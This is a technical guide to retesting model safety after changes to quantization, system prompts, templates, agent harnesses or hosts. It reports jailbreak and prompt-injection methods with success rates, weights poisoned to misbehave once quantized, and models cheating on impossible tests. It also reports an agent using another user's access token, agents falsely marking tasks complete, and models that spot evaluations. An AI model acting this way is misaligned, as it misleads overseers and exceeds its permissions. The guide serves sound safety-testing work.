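A repaired copy is a new configuration, so neither the earlier failed test nor the repair method's published results show whether it is safe. The tester should compare it with the original on prompts not used in the repair, because the copy may have learned to refuse only the prompts it was repaired with. The comparison should also include harmless requests, since a method that strengthens refusals can easily make the copy refuse those too.

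Extra repair can make the result worse. In Qwen2.5 7B's attention cache, keeping the first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two. Repairs can also interact, so a copy that passes with repaired weights and a 16-bit cache may still fail with the same weights and a 4-bit cache.

Someone can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. The quantized copy therefore needs its own testing even if the original passed, especially when the weights come from an unknown source.

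## Testing a change of system prompt or chat template

Two products can run identical weights at the same precision and still differ widely in safety, because the model receives different text before the user's message. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in long conversations with simulated users about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved appropriately in 60% of them without a system prompt and in 94% with the claude.ai system prompt. Few of the 4-bit copies compared earlier showed a difference as large as these 34 points.

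### How standing instructions reach the model

Before each call, the serving software joins the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new request into one sequence of tokens, with the chat template's markers around each part. The last marker marks the start of the model's turn.

An instruction in the system prompt to decline requests for malware affects the first words of the reply in the same way as the request does, because both are part of the sequence the model reads. The model follows the instruction because training rewarded it for following text in that position, not because the software enforces it. How closely it follows the instruction depends on the model and the rest of the sequence.

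The deployer may have written only part of the standing instructions. The eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied load Markdown context files automatically, and nine of them support "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. So two people using the same product can send the model different instructions without knowing it.

A deployer might add or remove safety instructions, or add ordinary instructions about the task or style that happen to conflict with caution. The software might also apply the wrong template, so the model gets the intended text with incorrect markup. Each change needs its own kind of test.

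### Adding or removing safety instructions

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares four models with and without the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic sent each model single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, with its external safeguards off. The table converts the card's harmless response rates into rates of harmful answers:

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt |
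|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by about nine tenths, but the model also refused a few more harmless requests. Fable 5.1 was the least safe of the four models without a system prompt and level with the safest when it had one.

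Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, so the 5.33% includes many that discouraged drug use.

In longer conversations, the effect depended heavily on the topic. These are the shares of conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout, first without a system prompt and then with the claude.ai prompt:

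| Topic | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% → 94% | 69% → 90% | 63% → 90% | 58% → 100% |
| Child safety | 84% → 100% | 86% → 99% | 88% → 96% | 88% → 98% |
| Election integrity | 90% → 88% | 91% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 88% → 93% |

The claude.ai prompt has specific instructions about self-harm, including not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. The election results show no consistent gain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so testing both without a system prompt or safeguards should amount to running the same test twice. The card reports election scores of 88% and 93% for these two runs, so a change of 5 points or less could easily be noise.

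The self-harm gains are far too large to be noise, but they may be somewhat overstated. Anthropic edited the prompt shortly before launch to correct weaknesses that its reviewers had found in testing. If the final test used conversations similar to the ones those reviewers saw, the prompt might do less well on new ones.

Anthropic made the same kind of repair in June, when it addressed regressions in Fable 5's handling of self-harm largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt. API customers don't get that prompt. Anthropic encourages them to write comparable safeguards, but until they do, the results without a system prompt describe their products better than the results with the claude.ai prompt.

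### Instructions for coding agents

Anthropic tested the refusals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, in its coding agent Claude Code, with and without two additions. The first was a system prompt with instructions on recognizing defensive work and not improving malicious code, and the second was a reminder, attached to the contents of every file the model read, to consider whether the file was malicious. The test included overt requests, which asked openly for malware, and covert requests, which sounded ordinary, such as asking for better error handling, but involved improving a malicious file. It also included legitimate defensive work on similar files, such as reporting on how a piece of malware behaves.

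| Model | Overt requests refused | Covert requests refused | Defensive tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, neither addition | 95.56% | 52.42% | 87.00% |
| Sonnet 4.5, both additions | 100% | 96.31% | 91.64% |
| Sonnet 4, neither addition | 80.00% | 77.00% | 54.33% |
| Sonnet 4, both additions | 98.89% | 95.33% | 79.33% |

Without the added safety instructions, Sonnet 4.5 was much worse than its predecessor at refusing covert requests, and with them it was slightly better. A test of direct requests would have missed this weakness, since Sonnet 4.5 failed on only 2 of 150 malicious coding requests in a separate test without safeguards. The added instructions, which described what to allow as well as what to refuse, also made both models more helpful with defensive work, so safety instructions don't always increase over-refusal.

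Because Anthropic added the prompt and the reminder together, the table can't show what the reminder did by itself. Anthropic looked at the reminder separately for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. It found that adding the reminder to the Claude Code system prompt gave no further benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. Anthropic now uses the reminder only with models that benefit from it.

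The card lists only each model's better score: 96.72% of malicious requests refused for Mythos Preview and 83.31% for Opus 4.6, both without the reminder, and 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6 with it. These figures are a fair guide to Claude Code as Anthropic ships it, but comparing them wouldn't show the reminder's effect. An instruction can help one model and do nothing for another, so a deployer who changes models should retest the old instructions.

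Anthropic now runs this test with the Claude Code prompt by default, so the 90.3% refusal rate it reports for Mythos 5.1 doesn't cover the same weights in another developer's coding agent. That agent's prompt may have no rules about harmful requests. Prompts also change between releases. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight harnesses released about three months apart and found that rules about behavior were moving from the prompt text into configuration settings. If a harness's prompt doesn't mention harmful requests, the product relies on the weights and external safeguards to refuse them.

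### An instruction not to cheat

Instructions can also affect behavior that has nothing to do with refusing requests. Anthropic gave three models coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, and measured how often each one cheated to make its solution appear to work. One version of the test had no extra instruction and the other explicitly discouraged cheating. Anthropic published the rates as a chart, and *Claude Code*, a page in an independent wiki about the system card, gives them as numbers:

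| Model | No added instruction | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The instruction cut cheating by nearly half in Mythos Preview but by only a sixth in Opus 4.6. The models ranked in the same order under both prompts, so a claim about their ranking would carry over from one prompt to the other, unlike a claim about their rates. All six percentages are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests either that each condition had about 40 attempts or that the values were read from the chart and rounded. If there were 40 attempts, Opus 4.6 cheated in only three fewer of them with the instruction, which could be due to chance.

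Mythos Preview still cheated in a fifth of cases after being explicitly told not to. Anthropic also found during training that the model sometimes got around restrictions on its computer access, and that prompts asking it not to didn't always work. A prohibition in the prompt changes how often a behavior occurs, but a deployer who needs to rule it out has to restrict the model's tools or permissions.

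### Ordinary instructions that conflict with caution

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a July 7 update to code upstream of the bot had restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new system prompt.

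According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the old instructions told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. None of this called for hatred. Replies to most posts would probably have been rude at worst, but matching the tone of an extremist post meant writing something extremist.

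xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech reports. This is right in the sense that the weights had not changed when the behavior did. But the weights determined what the model did when an instruction about tone conflicted with its safety training, and another model might have ignored the instruction. xAI's statement doesn't include a comparison that could settle this, such as the same instructions given to a different model. The incident shows that this combination of weights and prompt was unsafe, and it leaves open how much the weights contributed.

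xAI took a different view of another problem that month. Grok 4 had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this and said that a fix to the model itself was in the works, according to The Decoder (2025). Until that fix arrived, anyone running Grok 4 with a different prompt could have seen the old behavior.

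A standard set of harmful requests could easily miss a problem like Grok's, because the harm depended on the tone of the post. The tester should read each new instruction and write inputs for which following it would be harmful. If the instruction is to match the user's tone, these could be abusive or extremist messages. If it is to always give a complete answer, they could be requests in which only one part is dangerous.

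Changes to style instructions are also worth testing. Simon Willison, who writes about changes to Claude's published prompts, notes that the claude.ai prompt for Fable 5.1 now includes an instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats brief. He doesn't measure whether this affects safety, and it may not, but a shorter warning could matter in a conversation about medication.

Deployers can also ask a model to say things that are false but not dangerous, and a refusal test would not detect whether it complies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew were false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low.

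### Errors in the chat template

Safety training uses conversations formatted with a particular chat template. If the software applies another model's template, the model may process a request as ordinary text to continue, and its learned refusal may be weaker. The evidence for this is indirect. In Patodiya's tests, two copies of a coding model solved about six times as many tasks with the correct template as with a generic one, but he did not measure refusals. The wrong template could make a model less safe, or it could lower the harmful compliance rate by making the replies useless.

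Some template errors are hard to notice because the replies still read well:

- The template has no place for a system prompt, so the software drops it or adds it to the user's message.
- The template inserts a default system prompt when the deployer leaves that field blank, so a test with "no system prompt" actually has one.
- The marker that opens the model's turn is missing, so the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. (Quantization can produce a similar symptom with a correct template.)

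The most reliable check is to save the final token sequence for the same conversation in both configurations and compare the two token by token. Comparing the text isn't enough, because one program may encode a marker as a single reserved token while another encodes it as ordinary characters that look the same on screen.

Users of a hosted model usually can't see the tokens, but they can check whether the system prompt reaches the model by adding a harmless instruction to it, such as ending every reply with a particular word. If the model does this reliably in the tested configuration and never in the new one, the system prompt is probably not reaching the model in the new configuration. Testers should fix any accidental difference in the template before the safety test and record any deliberate one.

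### Running the comparison

The tester should run the same requests with the deployed prompt, an empty prompt and several harmless rewordings of the deployed prompt, and keep everything else fixed. A harmless rewording changes the order, layout or phrasing of the instructions but not what they ask for. Here is an invented example with 400 harmful requests:

| System prompt | Harmful answers | Rate | Labels changed from the deployed prompt |
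|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 12 | 3.0% | – |
| Sections in a different order | 14 | 3.5% | 10 |
| Bullet points turned into sentences | 11 | 2.8% | 9 |
| Synonyms for some words | 13 | 3.3% | 11 |
| Same rules, half the length | 26 | 6.5% | 20 |
| Empty | 36 | 9.0% | 30 |

The shortened prompt more than doubled the harmful response rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%, even though the average across the deployed prompt and its four rewordings was only 3.8%. Of the 20 labels that changed under the shortened prompt, 17 became harmful and 3 became safe. This difference is significant (exact McNemar test, *p* = 0.003), even after correcting for testing four rewordings. The tester should report the range, 2.8% to 6.5%, along with the mean, and find out what the shortened prompt left out.

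The purpose of testing an empty prompt is to measure how much of the product's safety depends on the deployed prompt, not to check that the two are equivalent. In this example, the deployed prompt prevents two thirds of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give.

Testing a handful of rewordings gives little evidence about the others that someone might write. If five randomly chosen rewordings all stay within the margin, the 95% upper limit on the share that would exceed it is still 45%. With ten, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Rewordings that the tester makes up aren't a random sample, so they are better for finding a fragile prompt than for proving that a prompt is robust.

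The tester should also run harmless requests under each prompt, since the claude.ai prompt increased over-refusal in all four models. If the product allows long conversations, the test should include them too. For Fable 5.1, adding the prompt changed the result by about 5 points on single requests and by 34 in conversations about self-harm. If the tester picks the best-scoring version for the product, they should retest that version on new requests, because part of its lead is probably luck.

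### When the deployer can rewrite the prompt

A developer that sells access to a model can't test every system prompt its customers will write, but it can test an empty prompt, a few typical ones, and some that discourage caution, such as instructions to match the user's tone or never decline a request. If it wants to claim that the model is safe for any customer, it should base that claim on the worst result. It should report the rate for its own chat product separately and note that this rate depends on the product's system prompt.

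A host can limit what customers change, for example by putting its own safety instructions before the customer's text or by using external safeguards that work whatever the prompt contains. The tests should then include customer instructions that contradict the host's, because the model receives both and has to resolve the conflict. Neither limit is available for open weights, since whoever runs the model controls the whole sequence.

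A deployer who writes the prompt for a single product has an easier task. They can store a checksum of the tested version, run a short safety test after every edit, and run the full test when an edit affects safety, tone or the limits of the task. They should compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed.

The checksum should cover the final text that the software sends to the model. Grok's old instructions came in through code upstream of the bot, so a check on a stored prompt file might have missed them. If part of the text varies by user, such as dates, project files and skills, the deployer can checksum the fixed part and log the rest.

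## Testing an agent harness

Like a system prompt, a harness can change what a model reads before its first reply, but it also changes what the model reads and does afterwards. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of a set of chemistry requests when called directly, and to 72% when run inside a harness for drug discovery. In another biomedical harness, the rate stayed at 2%.

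### What a harness changes besides the prompt

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

Tools can make a model more dangerous even if it is no more willing to help. A model that could give only a vague answer to a harmful question might give a precise one once it can search a chemical database. Tool descriptions are also part of the model's input and may make a request look like a routine job.

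Retrieved web pages, emails and files enter the same token sequence as the user's instructions, so someone who controls a web page can hide instructions in it. This attack, called prompt injection, can make an agent do harm even when the user's request is harmless, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss it.

A harness that splits a task into steps can drop text between calls, as happened to the answer options in Gringras's study. That text may be the part that shows the task is harmful.

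A model that refuses a task at first may start it after being told to continue. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, ran some tasks in an autonomous mode, with no user present. If the model stopped calling tools without declaring the task finished, it received a standard message asking it to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused a task and then started it after two or three of these messages, so a test that ended at the first reply would have recorded a refusal.

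An agent can also do harm through its actions, whatever its final reply contains. While Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 internally, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub but hadn't logged it in. The model found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. The request was harmless, and a judge who read only the final message might have considered the task a success.

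Researchers have known for some time that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat won't necessarily refuse them as an agent. In October 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues released AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful multi-step tasks in 11 categories, expanded to 440 with variations. As Lee and colleagues note, it showed early on that agents may carry out harmful tasks even without a jailbreak. But a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the harness made the model comply, because the bare model might have complied too. To measure the harness's effect, a tester has to run the same requests with and without it.

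### Chemistry requests in five scientific harnesses

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with 50 requests that asked how to make a chemical compound more harmful. They sent the requests to four OpenAI models, first without a harness and then through five harnesses for chemistry and biomedical research. They used four kinds of prompting:

- direct requests, with no disguise
- roleplay, which puts the request in the mouth of a scientific persona
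- past tense, which rewords the request as a question about the past
- an adaptive attack called PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request in light of the model's replies.

For the first three, they sampled three replies to each request and counted the request as a success for the attacker if any of the three was harmful. These are the success rates for direct requests:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
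|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

STELLA changed almost nothing, while DrugAgent greatly weakened three of the four models. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model, stayed between 2% and 4% in every harness. Someone who tested it only with direct requests would have concluded that its safety carried over. The adaptive attack gives a different picture:

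| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% without a harness to between 38% and 60% with one. STELLA raised it by 52 points, although it had looked harmless under direct requests. CACTUS made GPT-5.2 safer against this attack but made the other three models less safe.

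The 2% for the bare GPT-5.5 looks too low, though. Simply putting the requests in the past tense succeeded on 26% of them, far more than the adaptive search did. A real attacker would use whichever method works best, and by that measure GPT-5.5's rate rises from 26% to between 52% and 60%, depending on the harness. That increase of 26 to 34 points is still large, but well below the 36 to 58 points measured with the adaptive attack alone. For GPT-6 Luna, the same adjustment leaves increases of 2 to 14 points, some of which could be chance.

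Fifty requests are enough to detect the large shifts. GPT-5.2's rise from 2% to 20% in ChemToolAgent is a rise from 1 success to 10, and the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on whether the original success is among the 10. But 50 requests can't show that a harness is safe. Even if STELLA had changed no labels, the true rate of change could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

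Counting the worst of three replies also changes the size of the shifts, and occasionally their direction. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate by 70 points on this measure and by 48.7 points on the average reply. With GPT-5.6 Luna and past-tense requests, STELLA raised the worst-of-three rate from 36% to 40% but lowered the average rate from 26.7% to 22.7%. The worst of three is the better measure if users can try again, while the average is more useful for estimating how many harmful replies a product will give. The adaptive figures come from one search per request, so nobody knows how much they would vary if the search were repeated.

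GPT-5.5 did all the judging, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. This matters most for DrugAgent, which lowered GPT-5.2's score on 50 graduate-level science questions from 62% to 28%, so many of its harmful answers may be useless in practice. ChemToolAgent is more worrying because it raised both the science score, to 68%, and the rate of harmful answers. STELLA raised the science score to 76% without increasing harmful answers to direct requests, so greater capability does not have to weaken refusals.

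The study doesn't establish which part of a harness is responsible. Lee and colleagues switched off some components and repeated the adaptive attack on two models:

| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

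Most of the increase remained without the tools, which suggests that the instructions or the way the harness organizes its calls matter more than the tools do. But the evidence is weak because STELLA kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce a final answer. Lee and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and say that removing a part can disrupt the whole workflow.

### One model on several surfaces

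The same model may also work through a chat window, a command line, a browser or a graphical desktop. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on several of these interfaces.

In a small pilot, an automated auditor gave the model a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. The auditor elicited kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, the model used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another, it helped with the accounts of what was clearly meant to be a violent gang. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in graphical settings, but it published no rates, so the pilot doesn't show how large the gap is.

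Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without asking permission. Changes to the prompt reduced some of this in coding but made no difference on the graphical desktop. A deployer who had reduced the problem in a coding agent could not assume that the same instruction would work elsewhere.

The refusal rates Anthropic reports also vary by setting. Without added safety instructions, Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of 150 malicious requests with a plain set of coding tools, 83.2% of malicious requests in Claude Code, and 88.3% of harmful computer-use tasks. Each test used different requests, so the 16-point gap between the first two rates doesn't measure Claude Code's effect on safety. A paired comparison would give the model the same task in each setting, for example by asking for the same harmful document in a chat reply and in a word processor.

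The prompt-injection results look even more dramatic. The table gives the attacker's success rates against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, its longer reasoning mode:

| Surface | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, with external safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Browser (10 attempts) | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Graphical desktop (200 attempts) | 20.0% | 85.7% | 64.3% |

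The desktop may be the weakest surface, but it was tested with a different attacker. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan built a stronger one because Opus 4.5 had already resisted every attack in one version of the desktop test. With the older attacker, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on the desktop was only 7.1% after 200 attempts, so changing the attacker raised the rate by almost 79 points. Anthropic also cautions that the new desktop test uses a simplified scenario in which the model always finds the injected text, and it expects lower rates in real use.

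The desktop percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, so they are probably based on 14 attack goals. The coding percentages are consistent with 40 goals. If attacks achieved none of 40 goals, the true success rate for similar goals could still be about 7%.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect either. It lowered the desktop rate from 85.7% to 78.6%, but on a separate Gray Swan benchmark for tool use, it raised the rate after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. A tester should therefore treat the reasoning mode as part of the configuration on each surface.

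Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that the attack success rate on a general Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result covers Anthropic's own software, so a different browser agent that runs Opus 5 without the same safeguards needs its own test.

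### Harnesses that make a model safer

A harness can also add protection that the weights lack. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) built a harness with four parts: a system prompt, a set of safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy on tool use. A language model read records of failed runs, identified the part responsible and proposed a small edit to it. *SHE* kept an edit only if safety improved and usefulness did not fall.

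Qu and colleagues developed the harness on 15 tasks from another benchmark and then tried it on AgentHarm, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent:

| Protection | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 33.5% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 39.2% | 51.1% |
| SafeHarness, an earlier design | 18.0% | 74.4% |
| Their harness before the edits | 19.8% | 78.4% |
| Their harness after the edits | 9.8% | 86.4% |

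The weights were the same in every row, so the harness alone cut the harm score by about four fifths. Most of the improvement came from the initial design, before the harness was edited in response to failures. SafeHarness also made the agent less likely to do harmless tasks, and the score for these fell from 75.6% to 68.2%. The new harness scored 77.9% on them before the edits.

For prompt injection, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, searched automatically through many complete harnesses and compared their best one with published defenses. The table shows how often 560 attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task despite the attack:

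| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Qwen3.5-35B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3.5-35B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 60.9% |
| Their harness | 3.0% | 39.1% | 0.9% | 63.4% |
| ROPE | 4.3% | 29.6% | 4.5% | 46.1% |
| Progent | 11.8% | 10.2% | 91.1% | 15.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. An attack success rate is meaningful only alongside a task completion rate, just as a refusal rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of over-refusal.

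The Progent defense cut successful attacks by three quarters with GPT-4o-mini but nearly tripled them with Qwen3.5. Wang and colleagues set up these defenses themselves, so a setup error could explain the increase, but a deployer could make the same error. Their own harness kept its advantage when they moved it unchanged from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5. But they had chosen it using the same benchmark, so new kinds of attack may succeed more often against it. On a broader safety benchmark, a harness found by the same method reduced a small Qwen model's failure rate only from 82.6% to 62.0%, and the model's helpfulness score fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

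These results don't conflict with those from the chemistry study. The scientific harnesses are designed for getting difficult work done, while the defensive ones contain explicit checks on what the agent may do. Both are called harnesses, so a general claim that harnesses weaken or strengthen safety isn't useful. The tester has to measure the safety of the combination of model and harness that the product will use.

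### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better if it can tell that somebody is testing it. This can distort a comparison of harnesses, because one harness may make the test easier to recognize than the other. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of tasks that it recognizes as tests and 10% of those that it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of the tasks in the old harness and 20% in the new one, the measured rates are

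0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% and 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

The model would take the harmful action in 10% of real tasks with either harness, but the new one looks more than twice as dangerous.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to measure whether models recognize an evaluation. They collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's staff and had a language model summarize the task in each. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, in which another model played the user and made up the tools' results. Finally, they showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which came from an evaluation.

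On these ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. Copying Claude Code's tools and messages helped, since Sonnet 4.5 picked sessions from the standard version of the testing software as more test-like 74% of the time. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, though, so the other models might have been comparing writing styles as well as environments.

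The safety scenarios, which gave the model a chance to sabotage research on AI safety, were less convincing. Models could distinguish them from the real sessions, often on the grounds that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. Making the tools more realistic can't fix this, because models can recognize the test from the task itself. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it acknowledges that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

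A model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognizing them, so counting mentions is not enough to measure its awareness of tests. Anthropic's system card reports later tests by the institute, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked to pick the evaluation from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

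A tester who has real sessions and permission to use them can repeat the institute's comparison in both harnesses. If the model recognizes the test much more often in one of them, the tester should make the environments more alike before interpreting a shift in safety. The tester can start by removing obvious clues, such as tools that exist only to enable the harm.

### Adding components one at a time

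The tester should first run the model on its own and in the complete harness, using the same tasks and the same judge. Without the bare model's results, the tester can't tell whether the harness caused a failure. If the results differ, the tester can add the harness's parts one at a time to see where the change appears.

The order matters because the parts can depend on each other. In an invented example, a test uses 400 harmful tasks and a harness with four parts: a prompt, tools, a memory, and automatic instructions to continue after the model stops.

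| Configuration | Harmful final replies | Harmful replies or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 8 | 8 |
| Prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt and tools | 12 | 26 |
| Prompt, tools and memory | 12 | 27 |
| Complete harness | 14 | 52 |
| Complete harness without the prompt | 12 | 49 |
| Complete harness without tools | 11 | 11 |
| Complete harness without memory | 14 | 50 |

The complete harness raised the number of harmful outcomes from 8 to 52. Removing the tools prevented 41 of them, and removing the automatic messages prevented 25. These add up to 66, more than the increase of 44, because the messages cause most of their harm when the model has tools. The tester therefore can't assign each part a fixed share of the increase, but changing either one would help. Four parts make 16 possible combinations, but these eight runs are enough to show that the effect of the messages depends on the tools.

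Qu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced one part of their finished harness at a time with its original version. Attack success rose from 5.5% to 6.4% with the original rules, 7.0% with the original prompt, 7.3% with the original tool policy and 7.7% with the original memory. Together, these increases are about twice the 3.1-point increase from using all four original parts at once. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that adding up the effects of separate changes can give the wrong combined effect.

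Removing a part can also break the harness, so the tester should run some harmless tasks in every configuration to check that it still works. A less disruptive option for tools is to keep their descriptions but return fixed, plausible results. Comparing this version with one without tools shows the effect of offering tools, and comparing it with the full version shows the effect of what the tools return.

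### Scoring actions

In the invented example, a judge who read only the final replies would have counted 14 harmful outcomes instead of 52. The tester should save every tool call and result, and check what changed in the test environment, such as which files the agent deleted or which messages it sent. The environment needs to be a sandbox with fake accounts and data, so that a failure does no real harm.

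Each run should get one of at least four labels:

- The agent refused before doing anything harmful.
- It started the harmful task and then stopped.
- It tried to take a harmful action, but the harness blocked it.
- It completed the harmful action.

The third label matters for reuse. Qu and colleagues describe a user who asked for the best note-taking app on their phone. The harness was supposed to let the agent recommend apps but not install them. The agent searched for an app, opened it and tried to install it. Only a general rule on high-impact tools stopped the installation. The outcome was acceptable in that harness, but the same model would probably have installed the app in a harness without the rule.

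The harness's own report of success can also be wrong. In the UK institute's autonomous tests, models often used the tool for marking a task finished when they had not attempted it. Software that relied on this signal would have recorded what were in effect refusals as completed work.

Agents' paths vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat each task several times in both configurations. The tester should also fix the limits on steps, time and retries, because a harness that allows 50 steps gives the model more opportunities to fail than one that allows 10. If the products will use those limits, the difference is part of the result. Otherwise, the tester should make the limits equal.

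### Including an adaptive attacker

A test that used only fixed requests would have missed the increase in GPT-6 Luna's harmful answers, so the test should include an attacker who adapts to what the system does. In misuse tests, the attacker rewrites the request. In prompt injection tests, the user's request stays harmless and the attacker rewrites the text that the agent will find in a web page, email or file.

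The attacker should develop attacks from scratch for each configuration, with the same number of attempts on each, because attacks designed for one harness don't always work on another. Wang and colleagues generated 82 successful injections that also left the user's task intact, and tried them on four other harnesses. Only 43 worked on all four. If a tester develops attacks on the bare model and replays them on the new harness, a low success rate may show only that the attacks were designed for the bare model.

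Replaying attacks in both directions is still a worthwhile addition because it can expose a weakness in the bare model that the search missed, as past-tense requests did for GPT-5.5. For each configuration, the tester should report each method's result and the success rate of the best single method, and repeat the adaptive search a few times to see how much its results vary by chance.

The tester should also confirm that the attack can succeed, by running it on a harness with its protections removed or on an older model with known weaknesses.

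## Testing a change of serving software or host

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Decoding was greedy, so every reply should have been the same, but there were 80 different versions. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

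A new host or inference engine can cause small variations like these, but it can also bring larger changes, such as lower precision, a different chat template or an extra filter. The tester has to distinguish the two.

### Why batching changes the arithmetic

A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software picks the fastest way to do each calculation at that size. With a large batch, one processor core may add up a whole row of numbers. With a small batch, several cores may each add up part of the row and then combine their sums. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders.

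The order matters because computers round after every step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, so the result is 1,230.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

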